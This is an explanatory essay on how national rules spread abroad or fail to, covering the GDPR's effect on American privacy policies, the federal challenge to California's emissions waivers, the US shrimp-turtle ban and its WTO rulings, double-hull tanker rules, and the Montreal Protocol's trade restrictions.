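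The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people rights over the information companies hold about them, such as the right to have it deleted. It covers businesses established in the EU and those elsewhere that target people in the EU. An American website that targets European customers must therefore give them these rights. The GDPR generally doesn't require the website to do the same for its American customers, so any European-style rights it gives them are a de facto Brussels effect.

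Bradford and others expected this effect to be strong because separating European data from the rest seemed difficult or costly. Google and Facebook appeared to prove them right in 2018 when they announced new privacy policies for users everywhere. Frankenreiter tested whether other companies had done the same, in work that first circulated as *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*.

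Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American sites rewrote their policies around the time the GDPR took effect, but a rewritten policy did not necessarily give Americans more rights. For example, Pinterest's policy for American visitors described the new rights but limited them to users in Europe. Amazon changed the policy on its European sites but not on its American site.

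A closer study of 150 American websites checked their policies against nine GDPR requirements before and after the law took effect. By October 2018, these sites met an average of 2.98 requirements for European users and 1.23 for Americans. Fifty-two sites met most of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans. The average for a comparison group of 96 European websites, which had to comply fully, rose from 1.57 to 6.13.

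The study also casts doubt on the usual explanation for why some companies extended the rights to everyone, which is that they wanted to avoid the cost of running two systems. If that were the reason, the largest websites should have been the most likely to treat Europeans differently, because they had more users to spread the cost over (a large q, in the terms used earlier). Among the 70 American sites that strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to treat everyone alike. A site's share of European visitors made no statistically significant difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to offer the same rights to all, perhaps because their customers care a lot about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that the biggest companies may have wanted to reassure users or persuade American politicians that no new law was necessary.

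Counting websites may understate the effect on people, since four of the five biggest online services chose a global policy. Privacy policies also do not record everything a company does. Research that Frankenreiter cites found that websites around the world used fewer outside service providers after the GDPR, even where the law did not apply. A change to a website's structure is harder to limit to one group of visitors than a right to request deletion. But a company may promise one standard and not keep to it. Facebook, for example, said in 2018 that it would use face recognition only if users turned it on, and then left it on by default for many Americans.

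By August 2019, more than half of American states had proposed broad privacy bills or set up task forces on the subject. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2019) argued in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that the main influence on these efforts was California's privacy act, which follows a different approach from the GDPR. They thought the GDPR had changed what companies did in America but mostly not what American legislators did. Frankenreiter's results suggest that even companies changed less than they appeared to.

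### When firms split their products

Firms keep two standards when they can cheaply tell customers or products apart. A website can guess a visitor's country from the internet connection, and an egg company can assign different barns to different buyers. Keeping two standards is harder when the standard affects a product's basic design or when one factory supplies several markets, as with Dow's chemicals and the Japanese cars.

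A company's choice between one standard for all users and different standards by jurisdiction can change as the costs change. In April 2018 Airbnb offered all its users the right to have their data erased, but by January 2019 it had limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions". Frankenreiter warns that if the EU makes its privacy law more demanding, other companies that now treat all users alike may decide to treat them differently by jurisdiction. New technology can also make this cheaper.

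Firms may leave a market if complying with its rules costs more than the market is worth to them. The legal scholar Kai Purnhagen and the economist Justus Wesseler called this an "Icarus effect" in 2026. One of their examples is the EU's law against importing goods grown on recently deforested land. Europe buys a limited and falling share of several of these commodities, so producers can sell to other countries instead. Each producer that leaves makes the strict market a little smaller, which weakens its influence on the rest.

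For leakage, splitting is much better than relocation because the strict market still gets the safer product. But products sold elsewhere don't change. That may be acceptable for a rule that protects a country's own consumers, such as a limit on chemicals in cosmetics, but it is a more serious failure when the harm crosses borders.

### How a higher government can remove the effect

California's car standards depend on federal permission, and in 2025 the federal government tried to withdraw it. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent federal agency rules by a simple majority. In February the EPA reclassified three of California's waivers as rules and sent them to Congress, which voted to cancel all three. One waiver had allowed California to require that electric cars make up 35% of new sales in 2026 and 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California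 Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The other two covered trucks.

President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is a decision on a single application, not a rule covered by the Act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, and the Senate's adviser on procedure had reached the same view before the vote, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The court had not decided the case by early September 2026.

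Firms do not always lobby for the strict standard they have to meet. In this lawsuit, trade groups for carmakers and car dealers asked to join on the federal government's side, and an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that three of them had a right to take part. A trade group for electric vehicles had asked to join on California's side. Companies that have built their business around the strict standard want to keep it, while those that lose money by complying may prefer to get rid of it.

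In June 2026 the EPA extended the same method to four more waivers, one of them more than fifteen years old. They cover cars, trucks and garden equipment. California sued again, and on 2 September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, blocked the move until the court decides the case. According to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* (Shepardson, 2026), California will indefinitely lose its power to regulate exhaust emissions if the administration eventually wins. The states that copied California's standards would lose those standards too, since they may only adopt what California is allowed to enforce.

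California's egg and pork rules have a firmer legal basis because they do not need a waiver. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' constitutional challenge to Proposition 12. Congress could still pass a law overriding such rules, as it could with state laws on AI. For British pork, the higher authority was the EU.

No higher government can cancel a sale rule that the EU or the United States adopts for its own market. Other countries can threaten retaliation or complain under trade agreements, but Bradford thought that such threats and complaints did little to restrain the EU and that disagreements among its own members would be the main limits on its power.

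## Import and port bans by one country: shrimp nets and oil tankers

A country can also use access to its market to change how foreigners produce or ship goods. In 1989 the US Congress barred shrimp from countries whose trawlers drown sea turtles, and in 1990 it passed a law to keep oil tankers without double hulls out of American ports. The targets of both laws could go elsewhere, since a shrimp exporter can sell to Europe and a shipowner can register a tanker in almost any country. The double hull still became the world standard. The shrimp ban changed the rules in about a dozen fishing countries, but most tropical shrimp trawling takes place in countries that still do not qualify under it.

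### Turtle excluder devices

Shrimp trawlers drag their nets through warm, shallow water where sea turtles also live. Turtles breathe air, so a turtle trapped in a net drowns if the crew leaves the net down too long. A turtle excluder device is a grid across the neck of the net. Shrimp pass between the bars into the back of the net, while turtles slide along the bars and out through an escape hatch.

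Turtle excluder devices release at least 97% of turtles and lose under 2% of the shrimp, according to *Wild-caught Tropical Shrimp Imports into the EU*, a 2016 report by CRPMEM Guyane, French Guiana's fisheries committee. The committee's fishermen use the device, and the committee wanted the EU to restrict imports from competitors who do not. NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, gives a similar figure for correctly built devices in *Southeastern Shrimp Otter (TED) Inspections Compliance Sea Turtle Capture Rates* (2014), but warns that a badly fitted one can trap every turtle that enters the net.

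The agency first tried persuasion, delivering devices to volunteers from 1983 and showing them how to install them, but too few fishermen used them regularly. In 1987 the government made the device compulsory in certain areas for offshore trawlers 25 feet or longer. Smaller boats could instead limit each tow to 90 minutes, according to the WTO's *United States* (1998). Many shrimpers were furious. In July 1989 some blockaded part of the Texas coast, according to a news report cited in Harte Research Institute's *Third Coast Lines* (2023). By the end of 1994 the government required the device year-round on shrimp trawlers from Virginia to the Mexican border.

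American shrimpers now had the same complaint about imports as British pig farmers. Unlike the pig farmers, they could also argue that because turtles migrate, one that escapes an American net may drown in a foreign one. Shrimpers' groups still make both points, according to National Fisherman's *Shrimpers demands action on turtle conservation standards*.

Congress responded in November 1989 with Section 609 of Public Law 101-162. It bars imports of wild shrimp caught with equipment that may harm turtles, unless the US government certifies the country that caught it. A country can qualify if its turtle protection programme and its rate of accidental turtle catches are comparable to those of the United States, or if it shows that its fishing poses no threat to turtles.

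The State Department at first applied the ban only to 14 countries in and around the Caribbean and gave them three years to adopt the device. Environmental groups sued, and in December 1995 the US Court of International Trade ruled that the law applied worldwide and ordered the department to enforce the ban everywhere by 1 May 1996. The department asked for another year because many big exporting countries could not set up a programme in time, but the court refused.

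The department also tried to admit individual shipments from uncertified countries if the exporter declared that the boats had used the device, but the court ruled against this in October 1996. The ruling made the ban harder to evade, because a country could otherwise have fitted the device only to the few boats that fished for the American market. Under California's law, an egg company could similarly change only the barns that supply California.

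### Certification and use at sea

The State Department reviews the list every year. In an April 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), it certified 36 countries and Hong Kong. Twelve countries, including Mexico, Ecuador and Nigeria, qualified by running a comparable turtle programme. Another 16, such as Argentina and Norway, fish for shrimp only in cold water, where turtles are rare. The remaining eight and Hong Kong use small boats with hand-hauled nets or other methods that do not threaten turtles. The department also approved particular fisheries in six more countries, including Australia and Japan. Farmed shrimp may come from any country. Every shipment needs a declaration form, which an official of the exporting country must sign if the country as a whole lacks certification.

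The United States can withdraw a country's certification to export shrimp to it. It barred Costa Rican shrimp from May 2009 to April 2010, according to The World's *Why you won't see Costa Rican shrimp on US menus* (2017). It also suspended Mexico's certification, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Shrimp Imports from Mexico Restricted* reported, though Mexico has since regained it. Peru lost its certification in June 2025 because its programme was no longer comparable to the American one (Federal Register, 2025).

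A certificate shows that a government has satisfied the State Department, but not necessarily that crews use the device at sea. Much of the evidence about what crews do comes from groups with a stake in the answer. American shrimpers quoted by National Fisherman say Section 609 made use of the device routine in Panama and led to steady improvement in Guyana, with a reported 100% pass rate in 2023. But a boat that passes an inspection may not use the device on every tow. The same groups complained that Guatemala, which is still certified, appeared to carry out no checks at sea. They also told the State Department that it applied its rules inconsistently (Cusick, 2024, *US shrimpers seek import crackdown over sea turtles*).

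Australia's northern prawn fishery has a better-documented system. Officers board about 70% of the fleet each year, and independent observers sometimes sail with the boats to record the catch. Fishermen were probably more willing to use the devices because they had helped to test and improve them.

In other countries, practice often falls short of the law. CRPMEM Guyane examined six countries that sold wild shrimp to the EU but could not sell trawled shrimp to the United States: Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Madagascar, Thailand and Vietnam. All except Vietnam required the device on at least some trawlers, but the committee could not conclude that any of the six was consistently reducing turtle deaths. In the Indian state of Orissa, few trawlers used the device despite years of effort, partly because fishermen believed it would reduce their catch by up to 30%. In Madagascar, reported turtle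 catches fell from 142 in 2004 to two in 2005, based on figures covering 30% of the fleet. The United States certified the country in 2007 but later withdrew the certification.

American enforcement was weak too. Until July 2021, US trade codes did not distinguish wild shrimp from farmed, so it was hard to tell how much barred shrimp was getting in. India, which the United States has never certified, sold it $26.4 million of wild shrimp in 2022. After the authorities began turning shipments away, sales fell to $390,000 in 2025, according to Southern Shrimp Alliance's *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026). India's government has since held 152 awareness programmes and 14 trials on boats, and has begun to subsidise the device. The ban appears to be changing policy in India more than thirty years after Congress passed it, although the trade figures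 do not show how many Indian nets now have the device.

Exporters that the United States turns away can still sell to the EU, which has no equivalent rule. CRPMEM Guyane estimated that the six countries sent the EU about 48,000 tonnes of trawled shrimp a year between 2009 and 2014. The estimate is rough because it assumes the same shares of wild and trawled shrimp for every country. It also does not measure leakage, since many of these trawlers would have fished without the device and sold to Europe anyway.

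The ban failed to reach most trawling for tropical shrimp. By the committee's figures, countries that could not sell trawled shrimp to the United States caught about 78% of the world's trawled tropical shrimp between 2008 and 2013. The United States does not depend on these countries for wild shrimp. About 61% of the wild shrimp it imported in 2025, by weight, came from Argentina and Canada, which are exempt from using the device because their waters are cold.

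### The Shrimp-Turtle rulings

Under the 1996 extension, Asian exporters had four months to adopt rules that Caribbean countries had been given three years to adopt. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. The case was decided under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods. Article XI generally forbids import bans, but Article XX allows exceptions, including one for measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources", provided that the country imposing them also restricts its own production or consumption.

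A measure that fits an exception must then pass a second test, in the opening paragraph (the "chapeau") of Article XX. The country must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that is a disguised restriction on trade.

The American ban was process-based, meaning it depended on how shrimp were caught and not on the shrimp themselves, which look the same whichever net is used. In May 1998 a WTO panel ruled that the exceptions did not cover a ban that made market access depend on other countries adopting prescribed conservation policies. If that ruling had stood, it would have barred most measures of this kind.

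The WTO's Appellate Body reversed the ruling in October. Its report, *United States* (1998), explains that many of the measures Article XX allows are likely to make market access conditional on a policy the importing country has chosen. Forbidding such conditions in advance would make most of the article's exceptions useless.

The ban passed the first test. The Asian countries argued that "exhaustible" resources meant things like minerals, since animals can reproduce. The Appellate Body disagreed because species can die out. It also found that the United States had imposed similar rules on its own trawlers.

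It failed the second test because of how the United States had applied it:

- American officials in practice demanded essentially the same programme as their own, whatever the conditions in the exporting country.
- They turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used an approved device.
- The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to do so with the four complainants.
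- It had given the Caribbean countries more time and more help with the technology.
- Countries that applied for certification had no formal hearing, and those that failed received no written reasons and could not appeal.

Congress left Section 609 unchanged and the ban stayed in force, but the State Department issued new guidelines in July 1999. A country could qualify with a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, even if it did not use the device. The department also promised that if a country seemed likely to fail, it would explain why and give the country a chance to respond. Meanwhile, the United States joined talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

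Malaysia argued that this was not enough, because the United States was still setting the standard alone and had not reached an agreement with the Asian countries. The Appellate Body disagreed in the WTO's *United States* (2001). It held that a duty to reach an agreement would give every country in the talks a veto over the ban, so a serious good-faith effort was sufficient. It also found the new standard flexible enough, since each country could choose its own way of protecting turtles. Malaysia had never applied for certification, so it could not show that the new system would treat it unfairly.

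Under these rulings, a country that wants to ban imports because of how foreigners produce them needs a purpose that Article XX recognises. It must hold its own producers to a similar standard and accept other methods that work equally well. It should make comparable efforts to negotiate with all the countries affected, and should not give some of them much more time or help than others. Its officials must follow a fair and open procedure. The exporting countries do not have to consent.

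The more readily the country imposing the ban accepts single shipments, the more easily exporters can divide their fleets. As a compromise, the US State Department now accepts shrimp caught with the device in an uncertified country only if the department has approved the fishery and that country's government monitors the device's use. In 2026 only three Australian fisheries and the one in French Guiana met both conditions.

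### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. Like most tankers of the time, it had a single hull, with one layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. A double-hulled tanker has a second layer up to about two metres inside the first, so a minor collision or grounding may tear the outer hull without releasing any oil.

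The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers carrying oil to the United States to have double hulls. Existing single-hulled tankers had to stop calling there between 1995 and 2010, on dates that depended on their age and size. Some could continue until 2015 if they unloaded well offshore.

Safety rules at sea traditionally depend on the flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship. An owner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another, such as Panama or Liberia, without changing its route or crew. Re-registering did not avoid the American law, which applied to every tanker that came to unload, whatever its flag. Relocating did not help either, since delivering oil to American customers by sea meant entering American waters.

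The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, followed in 1992. It amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, to require double hulls or an equivalent design on large tankers ordered from July 1993. Older ships would have to convert or retire, in most cases after 25 or 30 years. The IMO accepted the mid-deck tanker as an equivalent. This design divides the cargo horizontally so that water pressure limits the leak if the bottom tears. The United States did not accept it, and shipowners showed almost no interest in a design they could not use there.

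A tanker may work for 25 years, under several owners and on many routes. A new ship that could not enter American ports would have earned less and been harder to sell, even if its first owner never planned to go there. An owner cannot fit a second hull only for voyages to America. In Bradford's terms, production was indivisible for each ship, though not for a whole fleet.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe how MARPOL spread a technical standard for tankers. The standard became more valuable to each owner as more countries adopted it, and coastal states had their own reason to keep ships that didn't meet it out of their ports. This can produce a tipping point beyond which every remaining country does better by joining.

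Cost mattered too. A double hull added perhaps 10% to 20% to the price of a new tanker, but a tanker carries so much oil that the extra cost per barrel was small. If the double hull added $15 million to the price of a ship that delivered 12 million barrels a year for 25 years, the extra cost would be 5 cents a barrel before interest. Oil sold for about $20 a barrel at the time, so oil companies could pay the extra cost without buying noticeably less oil.

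### Older tankers and the effect on spills

The rules left old single-hulled ships in service for years, and shipowners could send their newer ships to America and keep the older ones on other routes. In 2000 the European Commission warned that tankers too old for American waters would start operating elsewhere, including in Europe, from 2005. The Erika, a single-hulled tanker built in 1975, had already broken apart off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

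The EU threatened to set its own timetable, and in 2001 the IMO agreed to retire most single-hulled tankers by 2015. In November 2002 the Prestige, another single-hulled ship from the 1970s, broke up off Spain and spilled about 63,000 tonnes. The EU banned single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports in October 2003 and set earlier retirement dates for the others. Two months later the IMO moved its main deadline to 2010. Flag states could still let some ships sail until 2015, but other countries could refuse them entry to their ports.

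Asian ports kept receiving single-hulled tankers for longer. In December 2007 a drifting crane barge struck one of them, the Hebei Spirit, off South Korea, and more than 10,000 tonnes of oil escaped. The accident shows that people in countries without a ban still bore a risk that the United States and Europe were removing from their own waters. It does not prove that the American or European rules diverted the ship to Korea, since it might have carried oil there anyway. Any such diversion was temporary, because shipyards were no longer building single-hulled tankers to replace the old ones.

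ITOPF, a spill-response organisation funded by shipowners, counted about 25 large tanker spills a year in the 1970s, eight in the 1990s and fewer than two in the 2010s. Double hulls cannot explain most of that fall, because the biggest drop came before 1990. Better navigation and other ship standards also helped.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing accidents. Using American accident records, the economists Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average spill size by 62% for tanker ships and 20% for barges. A double hull offers less protection when an ageing ship breaks in half in a storm, as the Erika and the Prestige did. In such accidents, the phase-outs may have helped mainly by sending old ships to the scrapyard.

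### Market share, inspection and cost

The United States, the world's largest oil importer in 1990, closed its ports to single-hulled ships, and the EU later did the same. This left little of the market for owners who refused to switch. The EU never joined the United States in restricting shrimp imports based on the nets used. Because the EU accounts for about 24% of world seafood trade by value, according to CRPMEM Guyane, exporters can sell shrimp there profitably without changing their nets.

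A double hull is also far easier to check than the escape hatch in a shrimp net. A port inspector can examine the ship's papers and the space between the hulls, and the crew cannot remove the inner hull after leaving. A shrimp crew can tie the hatch shut at sea and open it again before returning. The catch won't show that they did this, so the United States has to judge the honesty and competence of foreign governments, which is slower and more open to dispute than inspecting a ship.

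The turtle device costs much less than a double hull, but it gives people more reason to cheat. A shipowner pays for a double hull once and saves almost nothing by breaking the rule afterwards. A fisherman who thinks the device is letting shrimp escape can expect to gain on every tow by disabling it.

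## The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties

Exporters facing the American shrimp ban could still sell to Europe. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol had fewer alternatives, because every member had to stop trading ozone-destroying chemicals with them. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined. The trade bans helped persuade them, although India and China refused to join until they were offered money. But the bans did not apply to members, some of whom caused the treaty's worst later problems.

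### CFCs and the 1987 treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a free oxygen atom and can then attack more ozone (Gallagher, 1992, *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*). Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. CFCs do the same harm wherever they are released, so each tonne of leakage to other countries cancels a tonne of cuts.

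The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Talks on a wider agreement moved slowly until 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then CFCs were part of American goods and services worth $28 billion a year, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), and industry argued that it had no affordable alternative.

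The 1987 treaty required developed countries to limit their production and consumption of two groups of chemicals. They had to halve five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and freeze three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten more years to comply. At later meetings, the parties added chemicals and replaced the cuts with complete phase-outs. The deadline for CFCs became the end of 1995 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones, with small exceptions for essential uses.

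### Article 4

Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade between countries that have joined (parties) and those that have not (non-parties). The parties have amended it several times. The table compares the original wording in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* with the wording in its amended *Article 4*.

| Paragraph | 1987 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imports of the chemicals | Parties ban imports from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect | The same ban, with separate dates for chemicals added later |
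| 2. Exports of the chemicals | Only developing countries ban exports to non-parties, from 1993 | All parties ban them |
| 3. Products containing the chemicals | Parties list such products within three years, then ban imports of them from non-parties | The same, extended to some later chemicals |
| 4. Products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Parties decide within five years whether an import ban is feasible | The same, extended to some later chemicals |
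| 5. Technology | Parties discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals | Parties do so "to the fullest practicable extent" |
| 6. Subsidies | Parties give no new subsidies, aid, credit or insurance for exports that would help non-parties make the chemicals | The same, for more chemicals |
| 7. Exceptions to 5 and 6 | Parties may still export technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals | The same, for more chemicals |
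| 8. Non-parties that comply | Parties may allow imports from a non-party that meets the treaty's limits and reports data to prove it | Parties may also allow exports to it |
| 9. Unratified amendments | (No such paragraph) | A country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical |

Under the import ban, a company could not move its CFC factory to a non-party and ship the CFCs back. The export ban cut non-parties off from CFCs as an input. A country with no CFC factory of its own would lose its supply at once if it stayed out of the protocol, while parties could phase the chemicals out over years.

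Developed countries were at first free to export to non-parties, but an accounting rule discouraged it. The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption would now be counted as 100 tonnes instead of 80. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. The amended treaty banned these exports.

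Under paragraph 3, the parties listed six kinds of product, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and insulation boards. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties. They never drew up lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the phase-outs were due to finish before any new product ban could begin.

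The exemption in paragraph 8 makes the bans depend on what a country does, not only on whether it has joined. Taiwan, which could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, followed the developed countries' timetable, largely to protect its exports. The exemption would also help defend the bans under trade law, since discrimination between countries is easier to justify if it reflects their conduct. By 1997 nobody had challenged the bans at the WTO.

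Every country now belongs to the original treaty, but under paragraph 9 the bans still apply to trade in a substance with countries that have not ratified the amendment controlling it. In 2008 and 2009 South Korea exported a total of about 55 tonnes of HCFCs, weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses, to a country that had not ratified the relevant amendment. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the parties found South Korea in breach but took no further action because it had stopped the sales. The 2016 Kigali Amendment limits HFCs, a third generation of chemicals that do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. A similar ban on trade in HFCs with countries that have not ratified that amendment is due to start in 2033.

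### Goods made with CFCs

Paragraph 4 could have affected far more trade than the rest of the article. In the late 1980s, manufacturers used CFCs in making a wide range of goods, from circuit boards to flash-frozen food. A ban on all such goods would have threatened the main exports of several Asian countries.

The treaty's technical panel studied the idea in 1993 and found that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, but only at great expense. In others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, no trace remained. The panel concluded that the cost of testing would greatly outweigh any benefit to the ozone layer. The parties agreed. In *Decision V/17*, they called a ban "not feasible" at that stage but asked the panel to keep the question under review.

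By late 1993 most large electronics exporters had joined the Protocol, so the parties would have gained little by barring all electronics from any non-party that had not proved its factories were free of CFCs. Such a ban would have judged whole countries, as American officials did with shrimp.

### Participation or migration

Negotiators later disagreed about what the trade bans were for. Brack, a British policy researcher who wrote a 1996 book on the treaty's trade provisions, reports that some thought the main purpose was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others thought it was to stop the CFC industry from moving to non-parties, and that wide membership was a side effect.

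The aims of getting countries to join and stopping industry from migrating overlap, because an industry has nowhere to migrate once every country is a member. But they can differ in whether the bans need to be enforced. The bans succeed as a threat if nobody has to use them, while containing migration means enforcing them against the countries that stay out, which requires customs officers to recognise the banned goods.

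Very little migration took place. The OECD found few documented cases of companies moving CFC plants to escape the treaty. Its figures on CFC and halon use, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, allow a rough check for the European Union and 19 countries, including all the largest users. Between 1986 and 1994, eight countries increased their use by a total of about 59,000 tonnes, three-quarters of it in China. The others cut theirs by about 943,000 tonnes. Even if the treaty had caused the entire increase, the leakage rate would have been only about 6%.

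The true rate was probably lower. Millions of Chinese families were becoming able to afford refrigerators and would have bought them with or without the treaty. China had also joined the treaty by 1991 and was using the extra time it gave developing countries. The figures do not show how much difference the trade bans made, since companies had little reason to build new CFC plants anywhere once their biggest customers were switching to other chemicals.

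### From eleven ratifications to every country

The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Countries that cut back therefore knew that most of the industry would face the same limits. The treaty met this condition on schedule and came into force on 1 January 1989.

Few developing countries apart from Mexico joined in the first years. Membership grew quickly after the parties agreed in London in June 1990 to pay developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By September 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. The 24 countries still outside together had about 120 million people, and most were newly independent or at war. East Timor was the last to ratify, in September 2009, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023),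 a briefing for negotiators of a plastics treaty.

De Anzizu attributes the Montreal Protocol's universal membership to the trade bans. This explanation seems too simple, because the Basel Convention on hazardous waste has similar restrictions and the United States has still not ratified it. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, mention reasons for the Protocol's success that do not involve trade: the small number of sources, profitable alternatives to CFCs, financial aid and the treaty's flexibility.

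### Why countries joined

Rich countries had good reasons to act even without the threat of trade restrictions. Dutch and American researchers estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 with no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but would peak at about 10% above normal around 2060 under the treaty as amended in 1992. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated in the 1980s that the country would gain far more than it spent by cutting its CFCs, even if no other country did the same. These benefits are a better explanation for why the founding members joined than for why later members did. Ozone loss is greatest far from the equator and skin cancer mainly affects people with light skin, so India had less to gain than Canada.

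The largest producer, the American company DuPont, also came to accept international limits. In October 1986 it announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. These were expected to cost more than CFCs, so they would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also had reason to want the limits international, because under an American law alone it would have lost customers abroad to foreign CFC makers. The support of big producers made the treaty easier to negotiate and showed other countries that CFCs had a limited future. But it gave countries with their own CFC factories less reason to join, since those factories could have taken over the business that DuPont gave up.

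Cheap substitutes helped more with compliance than with the decision to join, because few people expected them. In 1989 DuPont predicted that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it had raised the figure to 49%. Electronics companies found they could redesign production to avoid the cleaning step, which saved Texas Instruments more than $300,000 a year. Discoveries like this made it possible to bring deadlines forward. They also made membership less costly for the countries that joined in the mid-1990s, but the founders and the first big developing countries had committed while the cost still looked high.

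India and China said openly that they would join only if they received enough money. A trade ban would not have hurt them much, because they had almost 40% of the world's people and large home markets, and could have made all the CFCs they needed. The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching a factory or training its staff. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for when India and China joined. The parties agreed on another $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

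The Fund's money arrived slowly at first, and each time countries tightened the rules, they had to negotiate over who would pay. Some countries rapidly added capacity to make the chemicals so that they could claim more compensation for closing it. The Fund still operates and has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC cuts in 91 countries, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

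South Korea, which joined the Protocol in February 1992, is the best example of a country that did so because of the trade bans. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of switching well above any money it could expect from the Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were the United States and Europe.

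At that point the parties had not yet decided whether to ban goods made with CFCs, and they dropped the idea 21 months later. South Korea was therefore responding at least partly to a threat that the parties never carried out and that would have been very hard to enforce. It had other reasons to join, including access to new technology and the ten-year delay for developing countries, so its case does not prove that the threat was decisive.

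China's refrigerator exports also fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, although companies that switched to CFC-free technology sold more. This helped persuade the government to plan a full phase-out by 2005, five years earlier than the treaty required. But the fall came before the ban on refrigerators from non-parties took effect, so Article 4 cannot have caused it directly. Foreign buyers may have avoided refrigerators that used CFCs by choice, or because they expected their governments to restrict them.

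The dates do not show how much each cause mattered. The ban on importing CFCs from non-parties began in January 1990, the parties agreed to create the Fund five months later, and membership grew after both. The OECD concluded that the Fund was critical in bringing in India and China, and that the trade bans then made staying out costly for almost every other country because so little of the world market remained outside. This fits the cases well. A small country that imported its CFCs and exported refrigerators had much more to fear from the bans in 1993 than in 1989, when many of its trading partners had not joined either.

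### Smuggling

Once developed countries stopped making CFCs, a black market appeared. Millions of people still owned cars and refrigerators that ran on CFCs, and refilling them was cheaper than converting them. For a time, CFCs were said to be second only to cocaine in street value in Miami. Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, about half as much as the European Union's reported use of CFCs and halons in 1994.

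Article 4 did little to stop CFC smuggling, because the CFCs mostly moved between parties to the Protocol. Developing countries could still make them legally, and developed countries could produce an extra 15% of their original output to supply developing ones. Russia, a large producer, was in breach of its limits in 1996. Recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits and look the same as new ones, so smugglers could often get new CFCs through customs by labelling them as recycled. They also diverted CFCs from shipments that were supposedly passing through a country on the way to another.

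In 1997 the parties agreed that every member must license its imports and exports of the chemicals, so that officials could compare the importing and exporting countries' records. They also banned any member still illegally producing a chemical from exporting used supplies of it. They rejected a tougher proposal to cut off trade with any member that failed to set up a licensing system. The OECD blamed smuggling into rich countries partly on the ten-year gap between their deadlines and those of developing countries. The later deadlines had persuaded developing countries to join, but the OECD thought that more money for them would have narrowed the gap.

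### Trade agreements between members

Legal trade between members can also raise consumption. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found that signing a new regional trade agreement, such as the one between the United States, Canada and Mexico that took effect in 1994, increased a country's consumption of ozone-depleting substances relative to its Montreal Protocol limits. Most countries had been consuming less than the Protocol allowed, so their consumption could rise with trade, generally without exceeding those limits.

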